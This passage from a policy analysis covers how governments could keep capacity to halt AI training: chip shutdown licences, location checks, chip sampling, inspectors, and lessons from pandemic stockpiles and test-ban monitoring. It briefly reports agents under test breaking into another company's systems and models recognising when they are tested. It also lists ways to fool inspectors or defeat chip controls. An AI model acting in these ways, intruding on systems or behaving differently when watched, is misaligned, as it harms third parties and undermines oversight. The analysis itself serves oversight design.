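A cut this deep would also stop most AI services. If the whole world used half of its compute for inference, as OpenAI did in 2025, a 90 per cent cut would leave enough for a fifth of existing inference, even if all training stopped. An authority that issued a separate licence for each chip could spare the machines that serve customers. But it could also spare a favoured company or an army, which Buterin wants to prevent. A designer has to choose between reducing the economic damage and making it harder to exempt favoured users.

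### Faults and sabotage

Requiring three signatures every week makes it easy to stop the chips by accident. If each body fails to deliver its signature on time once in a thousand weeks, perhaps because of a power cut or a strike, the chance of at least one unplanned worldwide stop is about 14 per cent a year, because the three bodies must deliver 156 signatures in that time. If any two signatures were enough, the chance would fall to about one in 6,000 a year. But two bodies could then keep the chips running over the third's objections, even if the third was the only one without military ties. Making each signature valid for longer would leave time for repairs, but it would also make a deliberate halt slower.

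An attacker could cause the same stop deliberately. With Buterin's design, disabling one of the signing bodies for a little over a week would be enough to idle most of the world's AI hardware, including machines that hospitals or power companies relied on. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) criticises the Chip Security Act for creating new openings for attackers, and argues that passing it as part of the defence bill has left too little time for debate. The security criticism applies much more strongly to a control that can switch chips off, because an attacker who compromised a location check could learn where chips are or falsify their reported location, but could not stop anyone's work unless the same access reached other functions.

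Security flaws can also make a restriction fail. Millions of chips share the same design, so a method that defeats the control on one may work on all of them. Manufacturers could repair some flaws with remote updates, but anyone who gained control of the update system might then be able to remove the control. A flaw could also remain hidden for years, because the control stays off until an emergency. MIRI's researchers rated the technological readiness of usage limits built into chips as low. The newer location software doesn't change that rating, since it only reports on chips and doesn't limit them.

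### Buyers who choose other suppliers

Customers may avoid chips that a foreign authority can track or stop. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that industry executives warn compulsory tracking would discourage exports and give Chinese competitors more of the world market. The executives have a financial interest in saying so, but the concern is plausible. China's cybersecurity regulator has already asked Nvidia whether its location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies.

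Supporters of tracking answer that exporters would fare worse without it. CAIS Action Fund argues that if officials cannot tell where chips go, they will have to restrict sales more broadly, which would also send buyers to Chinese suppliers. The United States has begun to make tracking a condition of easier access to chips. According to rebuilding.tech, BIS now grants one type of export authorisation only to applicants who can verify that chips have stayed in the intended country, and it names timed signals as a possible method.

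This bargain works for location checks because they place little burden on an honest buyer. An operating licence is a greater burden, since the buyer's business would depend on an authority that might one day refuse to renew it. Losing buyers would also weaken the halt. Nvidia's chips account for a little over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, so a control fitted only to them could not achieve Buterin's 90 per cent reduction even if every Nvidia chip had it. CNAS therefore suggests that countries with access to cutting-edge AI chips coordinate to ensure that all such chips contain the mechanisms. Those countries would have to include China, which is unlikely to accept a control run by the US government. Buterin's plan to put international bodies in charge and limit everyone equally is partly a response to this problem.

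### Checks that an owner can disable

Software is quick to introduce and draws few objections when customers can choose whether to install it, but that choice also makes it poor evidence of compliance. An owner could run Fleet Intelligence only on the chips that are where they should be, and the resulting report would show no violations.

Suppose that one owner in ten has moved chips illegally and that honest owners produce a clean report 99 per cent of the time. If the check is so easy to disable or falsify that dishonest owners also produce a clean report 90 per cent of the time, an owner with a clean report still has a 9 per cent chance of being dishonest, so officials have learned almost nothing from the report. If only 5 per cent of dishonest owners can defeat the check, that chance falls to about 0.6 per cent.

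AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that a firmware update, which changes the basic software inside a chip, would be enough to give an early signal of suspicious activity. Even if the check is imperfect, export officials can use such signals to decide whom to investigate first. If two rival states had agreed to a halt, each would need stronger evidence that the other had stopped, because it could not rely on a clean report from software that the other side could switch off.

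A register reduces the problem by showing which chips should have answered but did not. A missing answer then becomes a reason to inspect, provided the owner must explain it within a fixed time and faces a penalty for failing to. Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who do not comply with its new requirement.

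## Training people who can inspect data centres and developers

A chip that stops responding is only a reason to look more closely, so a government needs inspectors who can visit a site and understand what they see. They check which machines are present at a data centre and what those machines are doing. They also find out what a developer has trained, what it plans to train next and how its models behave.

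### Inspecting a data centre

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would give inspectors a list of chips to check. Each state would declare the location, type, number, serial numbers and connections of the chips in its large clusters, and update the list at least every 90 days. It would announce transfers 14 days ahead so that inspectors could watch. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction, so an owner could not explain missing chips by claiming that they had failed.

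On arrival, inspectors would have to stop the owner from moving chips, because the owner could otherwise show them the same servers in two rooms. They could put numbered seals on the halls they had not yet counted and set up cameras at the loading bays. Then they would check randomly chosen serial numbers against the list.

Power readings can reveal chips that the owner never listed and that a count would miss. A hall with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts at full load, so if a hall listed as holding that many is drawing 15, the list is probably incomplete. Inspectors should take the reading with their own meter, at a point that no other power cable into the building can bypass.

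The network links between chips help show what the chips are doing. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster links than inference does. Inspectors could trace the cables to confirm that a cluster meant for serving customers has only slow links, though this test becomes weaker as developers learn to train with less communication between chips.

Inspectors can fairly easily confirm that equipment is off, because power use falls to almost nothing and they can seal the switches and leave a camera running. Confirming that a running cluster does only permitted work is much harder. Under the draft treaty, the operator would declare its workloads, and officials could rerun some of them to check the declaration. Inspectors would also have to add up the declared chip-hours, because reruns cannot reveal a job that the operator left off the list. If they could not get enough assurance, the chips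 would have to stay off.

According to the treaty's commentary, inspectors can detect the training of a new model far more easily than dangerous use of an existing one, such as for AI research. A halt that allows inference therefore needs more and better inspectors than a complete shutdown.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors cannot open every server, so they sample at random, as they would to check a chip register. If a share *m* of the declared chips is missing, a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap takes

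*s* = log 0.05 / log(1 − *m*)

checks. If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, the answer is 299, or about 300.

Checking 300 chips detects a 1 per cent shortfall about as reliably on a list of a million chips as on a list of 100,000. But 1 per cent of a million is 10,000 chips, which may be enough to train a frontier model. An inspectorate should therefore decide how many missing chips it can tolerate and set the sample size accordingly.

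| Chips missing from a list of 100,000 | Share missing | Checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 per cent | About 300 |
| 100 | 0.1 per cent | About 3,000 |
| 16 | 0.016 per cent | About 17,000 |

The draft treaty limits an unmonitored cluster to 16 H100s. Inspectors could not make 17,000 checks by hand at every large data centre, so random checks protect mainly against large diversions. Location signals, which cost far less per chip, can narrow the search for smaller diversions.

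The calculation assumes that each check is independent. Servers often hold eight AI chips, and a smuggler would probably take the whole server. Reading all eight serial numbers in a server then reveals little more than reading one, so inspectors need to visit about 300 servers rather than 38. If two people need 15 minutes for each server, three pairs would finish in a little over three working days. Inspectors must also choose the sample themselves and reveal it a few servers at a time, or the owner could replace missing servers overnight.

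A single gap is weak evidence of cheating. If one record in a thousand contains an innocent error, inspectors who check 300 records will find at least one 26 per cent of the time. They need a rule for what to do then, such as drawing a second, larger sample before they accuse anyone.

### Inspecting a developer

At a developer, inspectors would work mostly with records and people. They would start by comparing the training plans, which set out the size and purpose of each run, with the compute logs, which show which chips each job used and for how long.

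Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days and runs them at 40 per cent of their top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each. That comes to about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the company's records account for only 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the inspectors have to ask about the other 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly what it took to train DeepSeek-R1. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed runs or small experiments. An inspector needs to have run large training jobs to know how much waste is normal.

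Interpreting test results requires similar judgement. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the booking would pass an agent that made a serious mistake along the way. Inspectors therefore need the full record of what a model did as well as its score.

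Inspectors also need to see models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Those problems arose much earlier in development. A model can cause harm while only the developer's staff are using it, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which makes a good result harder to trust. Apollo sells evaluation and monitoring services, so it has an interest in deeper access, but its account of the incident supports the case for inspecting models before release.

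Such investigations can take longer than planned. To investigate that incident, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six days over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They noticed gaps in the data that OpenAI had given them and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Less experienced investigators might have accepted the first set.

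Interviews with staff can fill gaps in the records. Inspectors would interview engineers one at a time, without a manager in the room, and ask each to describe the same training run. The draft treaty would also protect whistleblowers, because employees who expect to lose their jobs for speaking have good reason to withhold information.

| What inspectors examine | Skills they need | How a company could mislead them |
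|---|---|---|
| Data centre: chips and inventory | Server hardware, sampling | Showing the same chips twice |
| Data centre: seals and cameras | Handling evidence, spotting tampering | Using an entrance that has no seal |
| Data centre: power and network links | Electrical and network engineering | Bringing in power by another cable |
| Data centre: declared workloads | Running AI models, computer forensics | Leaving some jobs off the list |
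| Developer: training plans | Experience of large training runs | Splitting one run into several |
| Developer: compute logs | Data analysis, auditing | Editing the logs before handing them over |
| Developer: test results | Designing and criticising tests | Testing a weaker version of the model |
| Developer: staff accounts | Interviewing, employment law | Coaching staff beforehand |

Data-centre inspectors could come from building engineering, telecoms or customs, and would need some training in AI hardware. The first three tasks in inspecting developers require people who already understand frontier models, the same people AI companies most want to hire.

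### What governments have now

Four public bodies already do part of this work.

| Body | Money and staff | Access |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | Voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year; more than three times CAISI's staff | Voluntary |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its duties | Compulsory for models on the EU market |
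| US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | $191 million in fiscal 2024, for all export controls | Compulsory in the United States; depends on the host government abroad |

The range for the British institute's budget comes from two comparisons. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts $15 million for CAISI this year, including half the loan, and puts the British institute's budget at almost six times that.

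CAISI has strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. But Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to them. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to give the government early access to their models. The companies could presumably withdraw that access.

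The centre's position inside the government is also weak. It stopped publishing its assessments in June and has no permanent head. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials will move to the White House. Some observers told Associated Press that this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear political interference with its findings.

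In 2026, the Commerce Department temporarily blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, with export controls. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a contest between presidential advisers and business leaders. A government can therefore have the power to restrict AI and the people to assess its dangers, yet make little use of their assessments when it decides on restrictions.

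The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it has built more influence. OpenAI and Anthropic's safety documents for recent models list several vulnerabilities that it found and none that CAISI found. The British institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, so its findings reach officials who can act on them. This record suggests that an institute can learn a great deal from voluntary access if companies find its work useful, but it does not show that a company would open its records to an institute that might then stop its training run.

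The EU has the strongest formal powers over developers. Since August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to evaluate it, get access to the source code, and order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These provisions cover models and their documents but do not mention entering a data centre to count chips.

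BIS comes closest to having data-centre inspectors. Its agents can demand an American exporter's records and check abroad whether goods have reached the declared user. But it has posted only about a dozen export-control officers overseas, and they deal with everything from aircraft parts to chemicals. They also try to find out where a chip went, which requires less technical knowledge than finding out what it is computing.

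No body in the table combines technical staff with a clear legal right to inspect both developers and data centres. A government building standby capacity could give BIS the data-centre work and a stronger CAISI the developer work, but the two would need to share what they found. For example, an inspector may be able to explain a gap in a developer's compute logs only if they know how many chips are in its data centres.

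### Learning from nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Its equipment includes more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals, according to an agency description quoted in the draft treaty's commentary. This equipment lets inspectors spend their visits on what the devices cannot check. Data-centre inspectors could do the same with sealed halls and permanent power meters.

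New IAEA inspectors usually have a degree in science or engineering and some years of work experience. They take an introductory course of about three months, which includes practice inspections at nuclear facilities, and then continue to learn from experienced colleagues on the job. An AI inspectorate would need working data centres to practise in. A government could rent a small one, hide some chips, alter some logs, and see what its trainees found. The exercise would also measure how often inspectors miss a violation, which the sampling formula does not account for.

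The United States uses a different arrangement for nuclear safety. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. They see the plant on ordinary days and can notice changes that a twice-yearly visitor might miss. But they could grow friendly with the people they inspect, so the commission limits how long each inspector stays at one plant.

Resident inspectors would suit large AI data centres because they could confirm a shutdown within hours. Suppose a country has 100 such sites and each inspector costs $250,000 a year, including travel and equipment. Two inspectors per site would cost $50 million a year, five times CAISI's regular budget, and that would not cover inspections of developers. Limiting resident inspectors to the 20 largest sites and sending visiting teams to the others would cut the cost of the resident inspectors to $10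 million a year.

Training people to inspect AI developers and data centres may be harder than training nuclear inspectors. The IAEA inspects under agreements that states have signed, and it measures materials whose physics does not change, while AI inspectors would have to keep learning as chips and training methods changed.

### Pay, clearance and independence

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress that the government struggles to recruit model testers because they could easily earn more in private companies. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he wants experts to serve limited "tours of duty" in government. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year. His bill provides $20 million, the most that a procedural ceiling allowed, according to Transformer.

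Money is evidently available outside government. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, seven times what CAISI gets from Congress in a year. If governments pay inspectors much less than companies and nonprofits do, the most capable ones will work for those organisations instead.

Tours of duty would bring in people with recent experience, but someone who plans to return to an AI company may hesitate to offend it. For a year or two after inspectors leave, a government could bar them from joining any company they had inspected, and pay them during that time. Without the pay, the rule would make recruitment even harder.

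Hiring from the companies can also create political trouble. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. To make an inspectorate credible to all the companies it visits, a government would probably have to recruit from several of them and keep inspectors from inspecting their former employers.

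Inspectors also need security clearance to see military computing or the details of a model that could help someone build a weapon. In the United States, clearance can take many months, so the government would need to start vetting people before an emergency. It is also generally open only to citizens, which rules out many of the researchers who work there. Clearance would be even harder to arrange for an international inspectorate, since few states would clear a rival's citizens. The draft treaty addresses this by using more automated monitoring at sensitive sites and giving foreign inspectors less physical access to them.

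Attackers already target evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. An inspectorate holding chip locations and model details from every developer would be far more attractive to spies, so it would need security at least as good as the developers' own.

Finally, inspectors who rely on a company's own tools may get incomplete information, because a dashboard may omit a cluster and a log search may return only part of the logs. Inspectors can reduce this problem by bringing their own software, copying the raw logs and checking some entries against power readings. To do this, they would need the legal right to connect their equipment and enough practice to use it without disrupting the company's work.

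### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). As a first step, he proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

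Anthropic began hosting METR staff in October, on terms described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' internal design. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

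Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study this material and publish their conclusions. A state could learn from their reports which records are most informative, how long a proper review takes and where disputes over secrecy arise. It could then write better inspection rules and train its inspectors on realistic cases.

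The arrangement has only six evaluators, however. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic compares it to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's internal documents. Krell works in a related field and has not seen the arrangement from inside, but his concern is consistent with the METR and Redwood investigation, which took six days for a single incident.

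The withheld architecture also matters for enforcing a compute limit. If METR cannot see the number of parameters, it would have to estimate training compute from chip-hours, which would require the company's complete logs.

A bigger weakness is that the companies choose their evaluators and can end the arrangement. METR and Redwood acknowledged that when they wrote up the Hugging Face incident, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. Reuters also learned that the companies and evaluators had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would prevent anyone from comparing developers, which a state enforcing a halt would have to do.

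The pledges give officials no right to enter a company, and the evaluators do not count chips in data centres. Most of the practical knowledge would also stay with METR's staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation in November. A draft American bill, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor but would not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that outside auditors report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance themselves (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). To use that power, some officials would first need to learn the auditors' work, perhaps by spending a year on an embedded team if the companies allowed it.

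## Keeping unused capacity in working order

A government may build a register, fit controls and train inspectors, then go years without restricting anything. Meanwhile, legislators look for savings, experienced staff take other jobs and equipment ages. Nobody depends on the capacity from day to day, so officials may not discover that it no longer works until they try to use it. The best evidence on how this happens comes from health emergencies, because auditors and a public inquiry have examined what the United States and Britain had prepared before Covid-19.

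### How the parts decay

A neglected register loses its value quickly. If the number of AI chips doubles each year and officials stop adding new ones, the register covers a quarter of the world's chips after two years. If a tenth of the listed chips also change hands or sites each year without a record, the register has the correct owner and site for only about a fifth of all chips. The earlier figure of less than a tenth was for computing power, which grows faster than the number of chips.

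Inspectorates shrink more slowly. If 20 per cent of inspectors leave each year and the government hires nobody, a third remain after five years. A hiring freeze is tempting because it saves money without dismissals. Even if the government replaces everyone who leaves, two-thirds of its inspectors will have less than five years' experience.

Controls built into chips work only if the manufacturer includes them in each new generation and someone in government still has the keys and knows how to use them. Legal powers can become outdated even if the statute doesn't change, because better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of compute, which reduces the safety margin of a compute threshold.

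### Masks and ventilators in the US stockpile

The Strategic National Stockpile is the US government's reserve of medicines and medical equipment. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, it sent out tens of millions of N95 respirators, fitted masks that block most airborne particles. CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* gives a figure of about 98 million over two releases, while The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* gives 85 million. Manufacturers urged the government in mid-2009 to restock immediately, but it never fully did. In February 2020, the stockpile had 30 million masks.

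HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the US health department's internal watchdog, explains much of the shortage. The stockpile's budget had stayed roughly flat since 2002, and fell overall between 2010 and 2017, while Congress and emergencies added to its duties. Managers also had to store each new drug and replace it when it expired. Until 2018 the stockpile belonged to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and its officials could not ask for more money without taking it from the agency's other programmes.

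Managers paid for staff, buildings and security first and bought supplies with what was left. They gave priority to drugs that nobody could buy quickly in an emergency and relied on the market for masks. That would have worked in a local disaster, but in 2020 hospitals everywhere wanted masks at the same time. A government that plans to hire AI experts only when it needs them takes a similar risk, because companies and other governments would compete for the same people.

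Planning also lapsed. A group of federal agencies was supposed to review the stock every year, but it did not meet from 2018 to 2020 because of a reorganisation, and its last completed review dated from 2016. *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, also describes the suspension and reports that stocks often fell short of the recommended quantities between 2015 and 2021. In August 2019, a national exercise called Crimson Contagion showed that the country could not get enough protective equipment in a pandemic. Officials circulated the findings in January 2020, the month of the first American Covid-19 cases.

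Distribution, by contrast, went well. The staff used their plan for an influenza pandemic to ship 90 per cent of the relevant stock to every state and territory between 11 and 24 March 2020, but they had too little to send. An AI inspectorate could fail in the same way if its teams reached every site on their list within a day but the list was two years old.

The contract to maintain some of the federal government's ventilators expired at the end of August 2019, and a dispute about the award kept the next contractor, Agiliti, from taking over until January 2020. 24x7, a trade magazine, reported that 2,109 ventilators were out of use that spring, in addition to 10,000 that the government was holding back. KVIA's *The federal government had faulty ventilators. Then the coronavirus hit* instead counts the faulty machines among the 10,000, making up about 20 per cent of them. Agiliti's chief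 executive told The New York Times that he did not know whether anyone had been responsible for the machines between the two contracts. The newspaper could not establish whether the faults began before the gap, so the lapse may have hidden some of them rather than caused them.

Maintenance contracts can be valuable enough for companies to dispute who gets them. In July 2021, the government awarded Agiliti $16.9 million to store, maintain and prepare ventilators, according to a contract notice republished by SAM Daily (2021). GAO's *Vyaire Medical, Inc* (2023) records that the previous contractor challenged its exclusion from a later competition and lost. A government that hires a company to run its location checks should expect such disputes, and could require the outgoing contractor to continue until its successor has started work.

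### Exercise Cygnus

British officials discovered many weaknesses in their pandemic preparations more than three years before Covid-19 but left most of them unfixed. In October 2016, over 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic, and they drew 22 detailed lessons. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that work on 14 of the 22 was still incomplete in June 2020.

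The government set up a board in March 2017 to do the work and expected it to finish by early 2018. The ministerial committee that had asked for the board never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when the civil service was moving staff to plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. Hallett thinks the work would have been late anyway. By January 2020 the board had produced a draft emergency bill but had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care. A few lawyers can draft a bill, whereas extra capacity needs money and the cooperation of many organisations.

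Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. The unfinished programme may have been worse than none, because a minister who knew that nothing was in place might have asked more questions. Hallett writes that exercises and reports had become "an end in themselves". Another 2016 exercise, Alice, dealt with a coronavirus outbreak and produced 12 actions, but officials never assigned them to anyone. The association representing local councils did not learn of Alice until 2022.

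Oliver Dowden, a former minister, defended the transfer of staff. He said that planning for a no-deal departure had brought in about 15,000 extra people, whom the government could then move to pandemic work, and that this had made Britain "match fit". Hallett accepts that the planning had some benefits, including larger stocks of critical medicines, but objects that the government could prepare for one emergency only by neglecting another. AI inspectors would be especially easy to lose to other emergencies, because almost any serious cyberattack would create demand for their skills. The law could set a minimum number who must stay in their posts, though a government in a real crisis might reasonably want to break that rule.

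Britain also had some cheap capacity that was meant to lie idle. Its health research institute kept nine "hibernated" contracts, under which scientists designed studies in advance and stood ready to begin them in an outbreak. The contracts cost about £3.8 million in total from 2009 to January 2020, and Hallett wants many more. A government could sign similar contracts with electrical engineers, data-centre technicians and AI evaluators, who would keep their ordinary jobs and join the inspectorate in an emergency. They would still need security clearance and regular practice.

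### Thirty years of waiting for a test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear test explosions, opened for signature in 1996. It is still not in force because nine countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, Russia and China, have not ratified it, according to Anews' *UN chief says nuclear tests shatter trust, wants global test ban* (2026). The CTBTO, which would enforce the treaty, has nevertheless built a worldwide network of sensors and keeps it running. This is the clearest example of enforcement capacity maintained for decades before the rules it serves take effect.

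The CTBTO's monitoring network probably stays in working order mainly because people use it every day. Its stations send data to Vienna, and member states receive the data through their own national data centres, two more of which opened in 2025 (CTBTO, 2026). Tsunami warning centres also use some of the data. If a station fails, its users notice the gap, so the CTBTO doesn't have to wait for a nuclear test to find out. The network also had real explosions to detect when North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

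Dedicated funding has also helped. The signatories have contributed roughly $130 million a year in total, all of it for this work, whereas the American stockpile had to compete for money with its parent agency's other programmes. A government could protect an AI register's funding by charging chip owners a yearly fee. At $5 a chip, a register of 20 million chips would raise $100 million a year, and the income would grow with the number of chips to track. An H100 costs about $30,000, so few owners would notice the fee.

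On-site inspections are the part of the system that is dormant, because no state can request one until the treaty is in force (Oleson, *On-site inspections*, 2015). The CTBTO therefore rehearses them. It held large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and announced a third in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026 (CTBTO, 2025). About 250 experts took part, with some 150 tonnes of equipment (Africanews, *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires*, 2026). They searched an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for evidence of a fictional test (CTBTO, *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*). Smaller exercises came first, and staff decided at a workshop what to change before Namibia (CTBTO, *Lessons learned to action*).

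The sensors have a much stronger record than the inspectors. Nobody has carried out a real inspection under the treaty, and 12 years passed between the exercises in Jordan and Namibia. If 20 per cent of staff left each year, only 7 per cent of those who took part in Jordan would have remained for the exercise in Namibia. AI inspectors would need to practise far more often because their subject changes much faster.

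### How often to test

Suppose a component develops a hidden fault once every *F* years on average, and officials find and repair faults only when they test it, every *T* years. The chance that it is out of order on a randomly chosen day is

1 − (*F* / *T*)(1 − e<sup>−*T*/*F*</sup>)

The table assumes one fault every four years and 20 per cent yearly departures, with the government replacing everyone who leaves.

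| Time between tests | Chance that the component is out of order | Staff who took part in the previous test, when the next one starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 1 year | 12 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 3 years | 30 per cent | 51 per cent |
| 12 years | 68 per cent | 7 per cent |

A restriction may need all four components of standby capacity. If each develops faults independently at this rate and officials test them together once a year, the chance that at least one is out of order is about 37 per cent. With tests every three months, it falls to 12 per cent.

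In the earlier example, working capacity brought an average gain of 50. If a single fault left the government no better off than improvising, the average gain would be about 32 with yearly tests and about 44 with tests every three months. The difference of 12 is more than twice the 5 that the capacity cost to build. This overstates the benefit of frequent testing, since a government with a faulty register could still use its inspectors, but it suggests that a budget that covers construction and leaves little for testing is badly balanced.

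Hallett recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. That is too long for AI, because the number of chips would grow eightfold between exercises if it doubled each year. Yearly exercises with smaller checks in between would be more suitable, and most of the checks are cheap. A desk exercise, for example, takes little more than officials' time. They receive a fictional order to stop all large training runs and have a day to produce the list of sites and the legal documents.

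Unannounced visits cost more but show what a site is like on an ordinary day. A team of six inspectors, at $250,000 each per year, could make about 25 visits a year, at $60,000 per visit. The most expensive test is to stop a real cluster. If 10,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, a one-day stop costs $480,000 in lost computing. The training run could resume afterwards from a saved version of the model. A government could pay for a few such stops a year at sites whose owners agree, but it would learn little about how an unwilling owner would behave.

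Hallett also proposes that outside experts challenge the design of exercises. British officials had planned mainly for influenza, and none of their exercises had tested mass contact tracing or lockdowns. The designers of an AI exercise might similarly assume that a dangerous training run would take place in one large data centre. An outsider could make them practise for a run split among several countries.

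### Measuring readiness

A test is useful only if someone has to act on its results. Hallett recommends that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and, within six months, a plan that names who will make each change. The report on Crimson Contagion took about five months, so it would have missed the first deadline.

A published score would let legislators see a decline before an emergency, but it has to measure performance. In 2019, people in Britain and abroad widely believed the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. It had plenty of plans, so a score that counted plans would have supported that belief.

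| Component | A useful measure | A misleading one |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Share of the chips found at a site that the register lists correctly | Number of entries |
| Location checks | Share of silent chips that officials have explained within a week | Number of chips with the software |
| Chip controls | Share of sampled chips that stop when a test licence expires | The manufacturer's statement that the control is there |
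| Inspectors | Share of planted violations that they find | Number who have completed training |
| Legal powers | Hours from a mock decision until orders are ready to serve | Existence of a statute |

Good records are necessary, but on their own they prove little about whether a stockpile is ready. HHS Office of Inspector General's *ASPR Established Adequate Controls for Maintaining Physical Security and Inventory Records* (2025) reports that security and record-keeping were adequate at one stockpile site. Such an audit can confirm that the goods are in the building, but not that they are the right ones for the next emergency.

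Governments can also measure readiness by how long they would take to act. After its last explosive nuclear test, in 1992, the United States kept the ability to resume testing, and for many years its standard was to be able to do so within two to three years of an order. A similar standard for AI might require the government to be able to stop every large training run in the country within 30 days. A time limit is useful because officials can run an exercise to check whether they would meet it.

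Publishing detailed test results could show a company that wants to evade a restriction which checks are weakest. The agency could instead publish an overall score and the number of overdue repairs, and give the details to a legislative committee in private. An outside auditor should do the scoring, because an agency that grades itself has a reason to choose easy tests.

### Routine work

Regular use would keep much of the capacity in order without special tests. Officials who enforce export controls could use the same register and location checks, and every investigation would expose some wrong entries in the register. Inspectors looking for smuggled chips would visit data centres every week. Inspectors of developers would need other regular tasks, such as testing new models before release.

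Routine work can also use up the capacity it is supposed to preserve. The stockpile's masks were missing in 2020 partly because the government had used them in 2009. Managers who want to close many smuggling cases may cancel exercises to make time for them, and each new duty adds to the agency's costs. A legislature that gives the inspectorate everyday work would therefore have to reserve some of the inspectorate's staff time and money for emergency practice.

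The more serious difficulty is that capacity in daily use is no longer held in reserve. This matters little for the register and location checks, which have to run all the time anyway, although owners may object if officials use data from an emergency system to prosecute them for smuggling. The problem is unavoidable for the power to stop training runs. A government that used this power every month would keep it in working order, but it would also be restricting AI routinely.

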